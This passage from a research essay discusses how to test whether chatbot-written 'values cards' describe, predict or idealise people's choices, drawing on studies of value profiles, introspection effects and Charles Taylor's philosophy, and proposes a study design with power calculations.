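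Which result matters depends on what the card is for. A researcher studying what different groups of parents tend to do can work with patterns. But a chatbot advising a parent about tonight has to get a single decision right, and a card that lists curiosity as one of the parent's values may not help much with that.

A general profile also doesn't specify which of a person's many values apply to a particular decision. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) try to solve this for chatbots by scoring each value, multiplying its importance to the user by its relevance to the user's question. The chatbot then tailors its answer to the two values with the highest scores. These answers fitted users' questionnaire profiles better than answers the chatbot gave when it received the whole profile. However, Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that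 they aren't trying to predict users' choices, and the better fit doesn't show that users would have chosen what the answers recommended.

### Predictions from interviews about windows

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test for values cards because it predicted individuals' answers from their own interviews. The researchers interviewed homeowners about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them follow-up questions, and another 154 homeowners recorded answers to fixed questions.

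In the same session, the participants rated two mailers and two commercials from a window company and ranked two sets of three marketing claims. A language model then predicted these responses, using either demographics alone or demographics plus the interview and a questionnaire about traits such as price consciousness. The errors and percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Interview | Information for the model | Average error on a five-point rating | Pairs of claims in the right order |
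|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Demographics | 1.10 | 63% |
| Fixed questions | Demographics, interview and traits | 1.03 | 67% |
| AI follow-up questions | Demographics | 1.08 | 66% |
| AI follow-up questions | Demographics, interview and traits | 1.03 | 67% |

The extra information clearly improved both kinds of prediction for people who had answered fixed questions. The improvements were smaller for people who had talked to the AI interviewer, and could have been due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from the trait questionnaire, because the model always received it with the interview.

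People spoke to the AI interviewer for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for fixed questions, and covered more topics in three of the four parts of the interview. But predictions from the AI interviews were no more accurate. Deng and colleagues conclude that the subject of the questions matters for prediction, but that adapting the questions to each person doesn't seem to help.

This result is a concern for values projects because they rely heavily on follow-up questions, but it may not apply fully to MGE. MGE's chatbot uses follow-ups to move from a slogan to the criteria behind it, which changes what the person talks about, whereas both kinds of interview in the window study covered the same subjects.

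Interviews helped much more in the study of 1,052 Americans, but they overlapped more with what the model had to predict. The window interviews didn't mention the mailers, commercials or claims. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were better when the reasons a person gave for a response could be traced to the interview. A values card written months before a choice would often lack such reasons.

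A single earlier response was more useful than the interview for predicting ratings. When the model was also given the rating and explanation that a person in the AI-interviewed group gave for one commercial or mailer, its average error in predicting their rating of the other fell from 1.03 to 0.85. The added response may have shown whether that person generally gives high or low ratings. It didn't clearly improve predictions of how people ranked the claims.

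Even when Deng and colleagues gave the model each person's explanation of the response it had to predict, its average error was 0.74, and it put only about 81% of the pairs of claims in the right order. A card would rarely contain anything as relevant as these explanations. The model was a lightweight version of Gemini, so a stronger one might make better use of them. People may also react to an advertisement for reasons they can't fully describe. The participants' explanations of their reactions to the images and videos were much more intuitive than the model's, which sounded more like careful analysis.

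### Value descriptions written by a language model

The study most similar to a prediction test of values cards is *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). A language model read some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they considered toxic, and wrote a "value profile", a description of the person's values that would explain those ratings. A second model, trained on data from different people, then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

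They compared the profiles with three baselines: no information about the person, the person's demographics, and the past ratings themselves. To measure accuracy, they used a penalty called loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. They could then calculate how much of the useful information in the ratings remained in the profile:

share kept = (loss with no information − loss with profile) ÷ (loss with no information − loss with past ratings)

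If the loss were 1.00 with no information, 0.93 with the profile and 0.90 with the past ratings, the profile would have kept 0.07 ÷ 0.10, or 70%, of what the model could learn from the ratings. The best profiles kept more than 70% in all four large datasets. One of these datasets contained no individual people, because the researchers treated each value in it as if it were a person. The other three are good evidence that a short text can preserve much of the information in someone's ratings. However, what the model could learn from the ratings may be much less than a full account of how the person decides.

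The profiles were better predictors than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was already highly predictive. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They chose eight profiles and assigned each person the one that best fitted their past ratings. For the survey of American opinions and one of the toxicity datasets, these shared profiles predicted about as well as people's own. Even two shared profiles kept more than half of the useful information. In these tasks, the profiles seem to have mostly captured which of a few broad camps a person belonged to. A values card that captured only a person's camp could predict their choices better than a random stranger's card, but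 no better than a card from someone in the same camp.

The profiles also had an advantage over an interview because their writer had seen the person do the same task. One shared profile for the toxicity ratings mentioned a "high tolerance for offensive language", which helps predict how someone will rate offensive comments but is closer to a summary of their earlier ratings than to an account of what they value.

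The same advantage can produce very high scores. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), a language model wrote accounts of people's values from their answers to the World Values Survey. The paper reports an accuracy of about 91% for these accounts, and removing demographics barely changed the result. The 91% appears to come from a test in which the model filled in the same survey again, using an account that already contained evidence of the answers.

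Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a profile could instead come directly from the person, for example through an interview. Their method would then need few changes to test values cards, because the second model could take a card as input in place of a profile.

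## How the interview can change later choices

An interview may change a person's later choices, but a prediction test assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a parent gets a card about a child's curiosity after an interview in January. One evening in March, the child wants to finish something on the computer, and the parent remembers the card and says yes. A prediction based on the card would be right, even if the parent would have said no before the interview.

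The interview could also cause a prediction to fail. A parent asked to explain how they decide may talk about whatever is easiest to put into words, then later decide as they always did. Or the conversation may disrupt a habit that used to work, making their choices harder to predict.

### Giving reasons for jams, courses and relationships

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video guide to the experiment. After tasting the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others explained in writing why they had chosen their major. The jam ratings correlated 0.11 with the experts' ranking among students who had explained their tastes, compared with 0.55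 among those who hadn't.

In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, student evaluations of the courses) than a control group's did. Going through all the attributes seems to have made the courses look more alike. Someone who considered every criterion on their values card might have the same problem.

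Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, so the results for couples are more relevant to prediction. According to the blog Everyday Psych, the students in this experiment had been dating for about six and a half months on average. Half of them listed all the reasons they could think of for being in the relationship, and then everyone answered questions about it, such as how often the couple laughed together. About nine months later, the researchers checked which couples were still together. Students' answers predicted this better if they had not listed their reasons first. If an interview has the same effect, a card could predict someone's choices worse than a few quick questions would have.

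The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a book extract, suggests two other explanations for the jam result. Students may have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have confused or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

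The first explanation is less likely because the experimenter threw away the written reasons and the students rated the jams anonymously. The students may still have wanted to see themselves as consistent.

The jam result also doesn't show that people choose better without thinking. An experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage in making complex decisions after a distraction rather than after careful thought, although some psychologists have claimed there is one.

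### Posters that people later liked less

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used participants' own later satisfaction instead of experts' opinions. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Twenty-two students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans.

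After rating the posters, each student learned that she could take one home. She chose a rolled-up copy while the experimenter was out of the room, and only its blank side showed afterwards. In the control group, 20 of the 21 students (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons.

About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned them and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied than the control group. They scored −0.26 on a combined measure with an average of about zero, while the control group scored 0.26.

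Wilson and colleagues think the humorous posters were easier to praise in words. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking them as for disliking them, but about as many reasons for liking the art posters as for disliking them. They then adopted the opinions their reasons implied, with a correlation of 0.93 between those opinions and their ratings. Once they had the poster at home, they presumably stopped analysing it and went back to their usual taste.

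The fall in satisfaction is better established than this explanation for it. Among students who chose an art poster, those who had given reasons were less satisfied (−0.10) than the controls (0.23). Giving reasons apparently hadn't changed these students' choices, so under this explanation they had no cause for regret. But the comparison can't rule out the explanation, because the students' own choices determined their subgroups, and only six of those who took a humorous poster after giving reasons answered the later questions.

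When students rated posters and chose one minutes later, their choices matched their ratings about equally well whether or not they had given reasons. A values card could similarly predict choices well on the day of the interview but poorly a month later. Researchers who tested it only on the first day would then mistake a temporary change caused by the interview for an accurate description of what guides the person's choices.

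### When giving reasons has little effect

People who know a subject well seem less affected. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. Knowledgeable people's reasons tend to support the same attitude, so it matters less which ones come to mind. The poster results suggest the same. Among students who had taken few art courses, satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 after giving reasons. Among those who had taken more, it was 0.14 and −0.02. With so few students, the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance.

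McGlone, Kobrynowicz and Alexander (2005), in *A certain Je Ne Sais Quoi*, found a similar pattern in new experiments. Explaining their judgments led art novices to rate abstract works lower, but didn't affect their ratings of figurative works, which are easier to describe. Experts' ratings of both kinds were unaffected.

The wording of the question can also affect later choices. In a 2009 experiment by Yamada, which The Psychologist reported, people who explained what they liked about two paintings tended to choose the representational one afterwards, while those who explained what they disliked tended to choose the abstract one. This happened because the representational painting was easier to talk about, and so easier both to praise and to criticise. MGE asks people what they cherish, so it may favour the values they find easiest to praise.

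These conditions are partly reassuring for values interviews. A parent who has argued about homework for years knows the subject much better than a novice knows abstract art. But someone who has never faced a decision about abortion might pick that question and make up plausible reasons on the spot. Familiarity may not fully protect people either. *Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change*, a small 2013 study of 24 people who had been with their partners for more than two years, reports that their attitudes changed after they repeatedly listed and discussed their motives.

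It is less clear whether MGE's style of questioning helps. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that focusing on a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt attitudes the way giving reasons does. MGE's chatbot mostly asks what people attend to, which seems closer to describing an experience than to justifying it. However, McGlone and colleagues found that novices who merely tried to describe their experience of one abstract work judged a second work differently, even without being asked to describe it. A longer interview may not help, because analysing reasons four times changed attitudes about as much as doing so once.

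### Living up to one's answers

Asking people about an intention can make them more likely to act on it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. For example, someone who tells a researcher they intend to vote may become more likely to vote, perhaps because the question reminds them or because they want to keep their word. Published averages may overstate the effect, since studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

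A values interview gives people more to live up to than a single question does. Explaining a position may also make people hold it more strongly, even if it wasn't originally theirs, as in the choice-blindness experiments. But the interview's effect on later choices may be limited because a card rarely names a specific act, and a promise to vote on Tuesday is easier to remember than a general concern for openings in a conversation.

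If the interview strongly affects later choices, even a mediocre card could pass a prediction test. Suppose the chatbot gives a parent a card about keeping promises, which the parent had never particularly cared about. If the parent then adopts this value and starts keeping every promise about bedtime reading, the card will predict those choices well even though it was wrong when the chatbot wrote it.

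### Comparing three groups

Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying who has an interview and who sees a card. In December, all the parents choose what to do in 30 situations. The researchers then assign them to three groups at random:

- One group has the interview in January, and each parent sees and approves their card.
- Another group has the same interview, but the researchers keep the cards back until the study is over.
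- The last group has no interview until after the final choices.

In March, everyone faces the same 30 situations with the details changed, so they can't just repeat an answer they remember. The researchers measure how often each parent makes the same choice in both months, and how well the cards predict each month's choices. The percentages below are invented, and a stranger's card would predict 60% of choices throughout.

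| What the interview did | Same choice in December and March | December choices the card predicts | March choices the card predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered how the parent already chose | 80% in every group | 70% | 70%, whether or not the parent saw the card |
| Committed the parent to the card | 80% in every group | 70% | 78% if the parent saw the card, 70% if not |
| Disrupted the parent's choices | 80% without an interview, 70% with one | 70% | 62%, whether or not the parent saw the card |

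Discovery means the card describes a pattern that existed before the interview, so it should fit the December and March choices equally well. Commitment means parents start choosing in line with the card after seeing it, so it should fit better in March, but only for parents who saw it. If it fits better in March for both interviewed groups, talking was enough to change their choices. Commitment doesn't have to make parents less consistent overall, because they may also stick more firmly to choices that already matched the card.

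The December choices are essential because an interview can change people's choices in opposite directions. If it makes parents who value curiosity more lenient and parents who value promises stricter, the groups might still let the child finish equally often on average. The December choices also help because parents who see their cards can correct them. If the corrections made the cards more accurate, the cards should also predict the December choices better.

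Wilson's experiments suggest a possibility this table doesn't cover, that the interview might distort the card while changing the parent's choices for only a few days. The card would then fit neither the December choices nor the March ones, so it would look like a card from an incompetent interviewer. To detect this, the researchers could also have some of the parents make choices on the day after the interview. A card that fits only those choices probably captured a passing emphasis. The researchers could also drop the questions about why a criterion is wise from half of the interviews and see whether the resulting cards predict choices better.

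Parents who know that the researchers have read their card may also try to please them. In the poster experiment, students chose their posters unobserved, and a different person phoned them later. A values project could similarly have another team run the March survey, and explain the connection to the parents afterwards.

A small study could detect only fairly large effects. If parents' individual prediction scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 35 parents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 250 per group.

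### When change is the purpose

An interview that changes someone's choices may have served its purpose. Most participants in MGE's trial said the process clarified their thinking, and the institute presumably hoped it would. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card, for example, might reasonably consider the interview a success if it helped them remember to look to the Bible for guidance.

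Wilson and colleagues accept part of this argument, granting that attitudes formed by analysing reasons may be better informed and less impulsive. They also grant that examining the reasons behind a racial prejudice could be good for people, even if the change is only temporary. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-knowledge*, argue that introspection gives no direct access to unconscious mental processes, but that some kinds may help people build a beneficial story about themselves. A card could be part of such a story even if it doesn't accurately describe how its owner chooses.

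Philosophers also question whether reflection only reports existing attitudes. Ziff (2024) proposes that people can both form and come to know "committed beliefs" through conscious reasoning. If some values work the same way, a parent who concludes during the interview that curiosity matters more than a tidy schedule forms that value by reaching the conclusion, which makes the card true. Comparing the card with the December choices would then show how much the parent's values had changed, and a poor fit would not count against the card.

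This defence works only if the person keeps holding the value. The students who took home a cat poster had also made up their minds, and some seem to have regretted it within a month. Researchers who want their interviews to change people should therefore return after several months and ask participants whether they are glad of the choices they made, without first showing them the card. They should also stop presenting the card as a discovery about how participants were already choosing.

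## Reading the three tests together

A values card can pass one test and fail another. Someone may easily pick out their own card but make choices it doesn't predict, or fail to recognise a card that predicts their choices well. A researcher who runs only one test can't detect this mismatch. The meaning of the results also depends on whether the card is a description of past choices, a forecast of later ones, an ideal or a request to a chatbot.

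### Four people with different results

Nadia's card is about giving friends her full attention. She immediately picks it out of four cards, and a second interview produces nearly the same card. But readers who use it to predict whether she puts her phone away at dinner do no better than readers with a stranger's card. She may have a mistaken picture of herself, like the manager who interrupts people, or she may know that she looks at her phone and wish she didn't. To tell which, researchers can ask her to predict her own choices. If she wrongly predicts that she will put the phone away, the card describes a self-image. If she correctly predicts that she won't, it probably describes an ideal.

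Omar's card is about not owing anyone anything. It correctly predicts that he will turn down a lift to the airport, but he picks a card about generosity as his own. He may never have noticed the habit, or he may know about it and dislike it. Asking him which card describes what he does, and separately which one he would like to guide him, would help distinguish these explanations. MGE tries to avoid such cards by keeping only what people see as part of living well. It could still produce such a card if Omar described refusing a loan and the chatbot mistook his embarrassment for pride.

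Priya has her interview in March, while her father is recovering from an operation. Her card is about being there for someone who depends on her. She recognises it, and it predicts that she will turn down a work trip that month. In September, her new card is about looking for unfamiliar work, and the old one no longer predicts what she does. The concern may have passed with the situation, or she may have decided that she gave up too much. Klingefjord and colleagues expect both kinds of change, because they think values depend on context and people revise them as they notice what they had missed. If her father falls ill again, the March card should predict her choices again if her concern was situational, but not if she changed her mind.

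Tom approves a card about respecting others while staying true to himself. He can't pick it out from a set of four, his two cards are no more alike than two strangers' cards, and his card predicts his choices no better than a stranger's does. The card is true of Tom, but it would suit almost anyone.

| Result | Likely explanation | Counts against the card as | Leaves open that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
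| Recognised and stable, not predictive (Nadia) | A self-image or an ideal | A forecast | An ideal or a request |
| Predictive, not recognised (Omar) | A habit the person doesn't see or own | An ideal or a request | A forecast |
| Recognised and predictive, but unstable (Priya) | A situational concern or a change of mind | A lasting forecast or ideal | A description of that period |
| Endorsed, but fails all three (Tom) | A statement that fits anyone | A personal description or forecast | A widely shared ideal or request |

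A person's later choices can't show whether a card accurately described their past choices. Nadia, for example, may have given her friends her full attention until she got a new phone.

Omar's card shows why a project team has to decide what its cards are for. A researcher could use the card to help forecast who will accept help, but a chatbot that used it to advise Omar might reinforce a habit he is trying to break.

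### Whether there was a value to find

This reading of the results assumes that people have a value before the interview, which the card then describes correctly or incorrectly. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives a reason to doubt this assumption, which is awkward for MGE because Klingefjord and colleagues take their basic definition of a value from his work.

Taylor distinguishes between weak and strong evaluation of desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, gives the example of someone eating ice cream on a beach. They choose vanilla over strawberry just because they feel like it, which is weak evaluation. If they then see a child drowning, they regard saving the child as more worthy than enjoying the ice cream, which is strong evaluation. Values cards are about strong evaluations.

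In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Taylor argues that putting an evaluation into words partly shapes it. Carrigan (2022) quotes the central passage in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life*. Taylor writes there that what people want or consider important often starts out "inchoate, or confused, or badly formulated". Formulating it changes their sense of what matters, whereas calling a table brown doesn't change the table.

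Suppose a parent feels vaguely uneasy about hurrying a child away from the computer. One chatbot describes this as concern for the child's curiosity, and another as concern for treating the child with respect. The parent's unease is not yet a fully formed value, so they could sincerely accept either description and then come to care about somewhat different things.

On this view, the tests might measure a value the interview created. The parent may recognise the card because they learned to think in its terms during the interview. A second interview might create a different value, and the parent's later choices might match the card only because they adopted the value written on it.

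### Faithful and unfaithful articulations

Taylor argues that people who put a value into words are trying to be faithful to a sense of what matters that they had only partly expressed. They can do this well or badly, even though the words also change that sense, so he doesn't conclude that any articulation is as good as another.

Taylor takes a similar position on feelings in an earlier essay, *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He argues that learning subtler words for emotions can make someone's emotional life subtler, so words don't simply label feelings that already exist. But he also rejects the idea that "thinking makes it so", because people can't make themselves accept just any description, and they sometimes gladly accept one that others can see is self-deceiving.

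Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, quotes an example from Taylor's later work in which someone feels uncomfortable in a conversation and finally admits to being jealous. They hadn't put it that way before, but feel they weren't completely unaware of it. A card that described the same discomfort as a concern for fairness would be wrong, even if the person preferred that description.

Blattberg (2007), in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, objects that Taylor doesn't distinguish clearly enough between interpreting and creating. Interpreters have to stay faithful to what they are interpreting, whereas artists can make things up. It is often hard to tell whether a chatbot has interpreted or created. The words "loyalty and blessing" on the "Religious Adherence" card may express something the participant felt but hadn't said, or something the chatbot invented.

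An experiment could help separate the two. A chatbot writes a card from each parent's interview, and an editor writes a rival card that attributes a different value to the same story. Each parent gets one of the two at random, keeps it for two weeks, then sees the other and chooses between them. Suppose 80% of the parents who started with the chatbot's card prefer it at the end. If 70% of those who started with the rival also prefer the chatbot's card, most parents already had a value that the chatbot's card matched. If only 20% do, parents mostly prefer whichever card they read first. The researchers would have to explain the rival cards to the parents afterwards.

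### What this means for the tests

Taylor's reply is compatible with all three tests, as long as researchers use them to compare better and worse articulations rather than to check a card against a finished original. The recognition test needs the least adjustment, because someone with a partly expressed sense of what matters should be able to reject cards that don't fit it. The test is most convincing if the owner has never seen the card before, because then the card's wording can't have shaped what they recognise.

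A retest is harder to interpret because Taylor thinks each articulation changes people somewhat and they can never finish articulating. Two good interviews could therefore produce different cards. In an interview with Bohmann and Montero (2014), Taylor says people often understand a truth as the correction of an error in their earlier view. If a parent's card changes from obedience to curiosity, the parent should be able to say what the first card missed. If it changes from curiosity to promises to tidiness and the parent can't explain why, the interview is probably unreliable. People can also explain changes that never happened, so researchers would still need the control with two drafts from one transcript.

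Taylor also gives a reason to compare cards with choices, arguing that we should interpret what people say about themselves together with what they do. But an account clearer than the person's own would change their behaviour once they adopted it. That change may take time. Scripter describes how new self-definitions can gradually turn into habits, so a good card might fit someone's choices better after a year than after a month.

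A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. Taylor points out that someone who votes for a motion may be defending free speech or saving their party's honour. A parent may let a child finish at the computer because they value curiosity or because they want a quiet half hour. A card about curiosity would predict the choice correctly in both cases. To separate these motives, researchers need situations where each leads to a different choice, such as when the child wants the parent to come and look.

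### Weakness of will

People often do one thing while believing they should do another. Philosophers call this weakness of will, so failed predictions alone can't refute a card that states an ideal. Meijer quotes Taylor's later description of strong evaluations as independent of our desires and as standards for judging them. Nadia can fall short of such a standard and still hold it, whereas just preferring strawberry to vanilla today would give her no standard to fall short of.

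If a card was supposed to predict that Nadia would put her phone away and she didn't, the prediction was wrong, even if she thought she should and failed through weakness of will.

Researchers could use this defence to excuse every failed prediction, so they should accept it only if they have other evidence that the person holds the value.

The most useful evidence is which option the person considers better, which researchers can ask about separately from what the person would do. Suppose Nadia's card predicts 75% of her judgements about what would be better but only 55% of her choices, while a stranger's card predicts 55% of both. Her card then fits her ideal but not her behaviour. If it didn't predict her judgements either, researchers couldn't defend the card by appealing to weakness of will.

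The failures should also follow a pattern. Nadia should look at her phone more often when she is tired or expecting an exciting message, and less often when the phone is in another room. If she ignores her friends just as much when nothing is tempting her, the card is probably wrong.

Researchers can also ask what people noticed. Like MGE, *What the Hell are Values Part 2* treats a value as a guide to attention. It rewrites "being honest" as attending to any false impressions one might be giving. Someone may notice that a colleague has misunderstood them and still say nothing out of embarrassment. They have paid attention as the value requires but failed to act on what they noticed. The case that someone holds the value is weaker if they never notice such misunderstandings.

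This evidence is limited because people can call an option better without having to act on it, and they may just give the respectable answer. If Nadia never puts her phone away in two months and doesn't mind that she hasn't, it is hard to believe that she holds the value, whatever she says.

### One study with all three tests

All three tests could use the same cards. Suppose researchers recruit 300 parents, assign them at random to three groups, and expect 255 to finish, 85 in each group. As in the earlier design, one group is interviewed and sees its cards, one is only interviewed, and one is not interviewed until the end.

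The recognition test is quicker, but the researchers should run it after the prediction test because it shows people their cards, which might change any choices they make afterwards.

| When | What the parents do | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| December | Choose what to do in 30 situations and say which option would be better | The interview can't have affected these answers |
| January | Two groups do the interview, and one of them reads and edits its cards | The cards are fixed before the later choices |
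| A week later | A random half of the interviewed parents repeat the interview | Few parents will have changed their values |
| March | Everyone faces the 30 situations again with different details | Half of the interviewed parents still haven't seen a card |
| April | Everyone takes the recognition test | Seeing the cards can no longer affect the choices |
| April, afterwards | Everyone judges one more stranger's card, then learns which card is their own | This gives a false acceptance rate without affecting the other tests |

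All the interviews should start from the same question. In the recognition test, interviewed parents see reworded versions of their own card and three strangers' cards. Parents who weren't interviewed choose from the same sets as controls. Separate readers predict each parent's choices from that parent's card, a stranger's card or no card.

The main results should come from the group that hasn't seen its cards. The researchers should publish their standards for failure before they collect any data. These would be reasonable:

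| What they measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Parents who pick out their own card | Fewer than 30 of 85 |
| Criteria that recur on the parent's second card, compared with a stranger's second card | An advantage of less than 20 percentage points |
| March choices predicted from the parent's card, compared with a stranger's | An advantage of less than 4 points |
| The same comparison for December choices | An advantage of less than 4 points |
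| The same comparison for the options parents call better in March | An advantage of less than 4 points |

The three comparisons of predictions test the cards as forecasts, descriptions of the past and ideals. If the cards fail the test on the March choices but pass the one on what parents call better, the project can present them as ideals but should stop using them as forecasts. To test the cards as requests, the researchers would have to add choices between chatbot replies. A high endorsement rate shouldn't overturn a failure on any of these tests.

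The 20-point and 4-point standards are matters of judgement, and a project with a different purpose could choose others. The project should also report the margin of error, because results of 3.8 and 4.2 points hardly differ even though they fall on opposite sides of the 4-point standard.

The researchers should look at how the results combine as well as at the averages. If the cards improve predictions by 6 points on average, the whole gain might come from parents who recognised their cards, or from people like Omar who didn't. Comparing the two groups would show which.

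The study can't reliably sort individual parents into the four patterns. A parent who guesses has a 25% chance of picking the right card, and with 30 two-option situations, a prediction score can easily be 9 points too high or too low by luck. A parent whose results match Nadia's pattern might match Tom's in a repeat of the study.

### How many people the study needs

The recognition test gives a useful minimum. Suppose 40% of parents would pick their own card out of four, compared with 25% if everyone guessed. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when everyone is guessing. The number of people they need is approximately:

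n = [1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 1.59 ÷ 0.0225, or about 71 people.

This formula slightly overstates the power because the number of correct choices must be a whole number. With 71 parents, at least 26 would have to choose correctly, and the actual power would be about 76%. With 85, at least 30 would have to, and the power would be about 84%, so the study above uses 85 per group.

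A true rate of 40% would still be only a modest success, with a corrected score of 0.20. Detecting a rate of 30% would take about 610 people. A failure with 85 parents therefore makes it unlikely that many people recognise their card, though some may.

If the researchers write the distractors themselves, they have to estimate the chance rate from a control group and would need about 152 people in each group to tell 40% from 25%.

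The prediction test can use the same 85 parents. If the advantage of a parent's own card over a stranger's has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across parents, the study has 80% power to detect an average advantage of about 3.6 points. Comparing parents who saw their cards with parents who didn't is less precise because they are different people, and the study could detect a difference of about 5 points.

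### Which test to run first

If money is short, most projects should start with the recognition test. A 15-minute interview and a 10-minute test with 85 people would take about 35 hours of participants' time. Researchers don't have to write and pilot 30 situations or wait two months for the choices. A project that already has first drafts of its cards could skip the interviews and invite the people it has already interviewed back for the test.

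The recognition test also checks the simplest explanation for high endorsement rates, which is that the cards would suit almost anyone. The test works only if the cards are reworded and all come from the same question. If people can't tell their own card from the others, the project should probably improve its interview before paying for a longer study.

Before recruiting anyone, the project can redraft cards from its saved transcripts, and fix the drafting first if the results vary a lot.

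A project that wants only to forecast behaviour should make an exception and start with the prediction test, even if it can run only a small one. Omar's card would be useful to such a project even though he can't recognise it, but a recognition test might lead the project to discard it.
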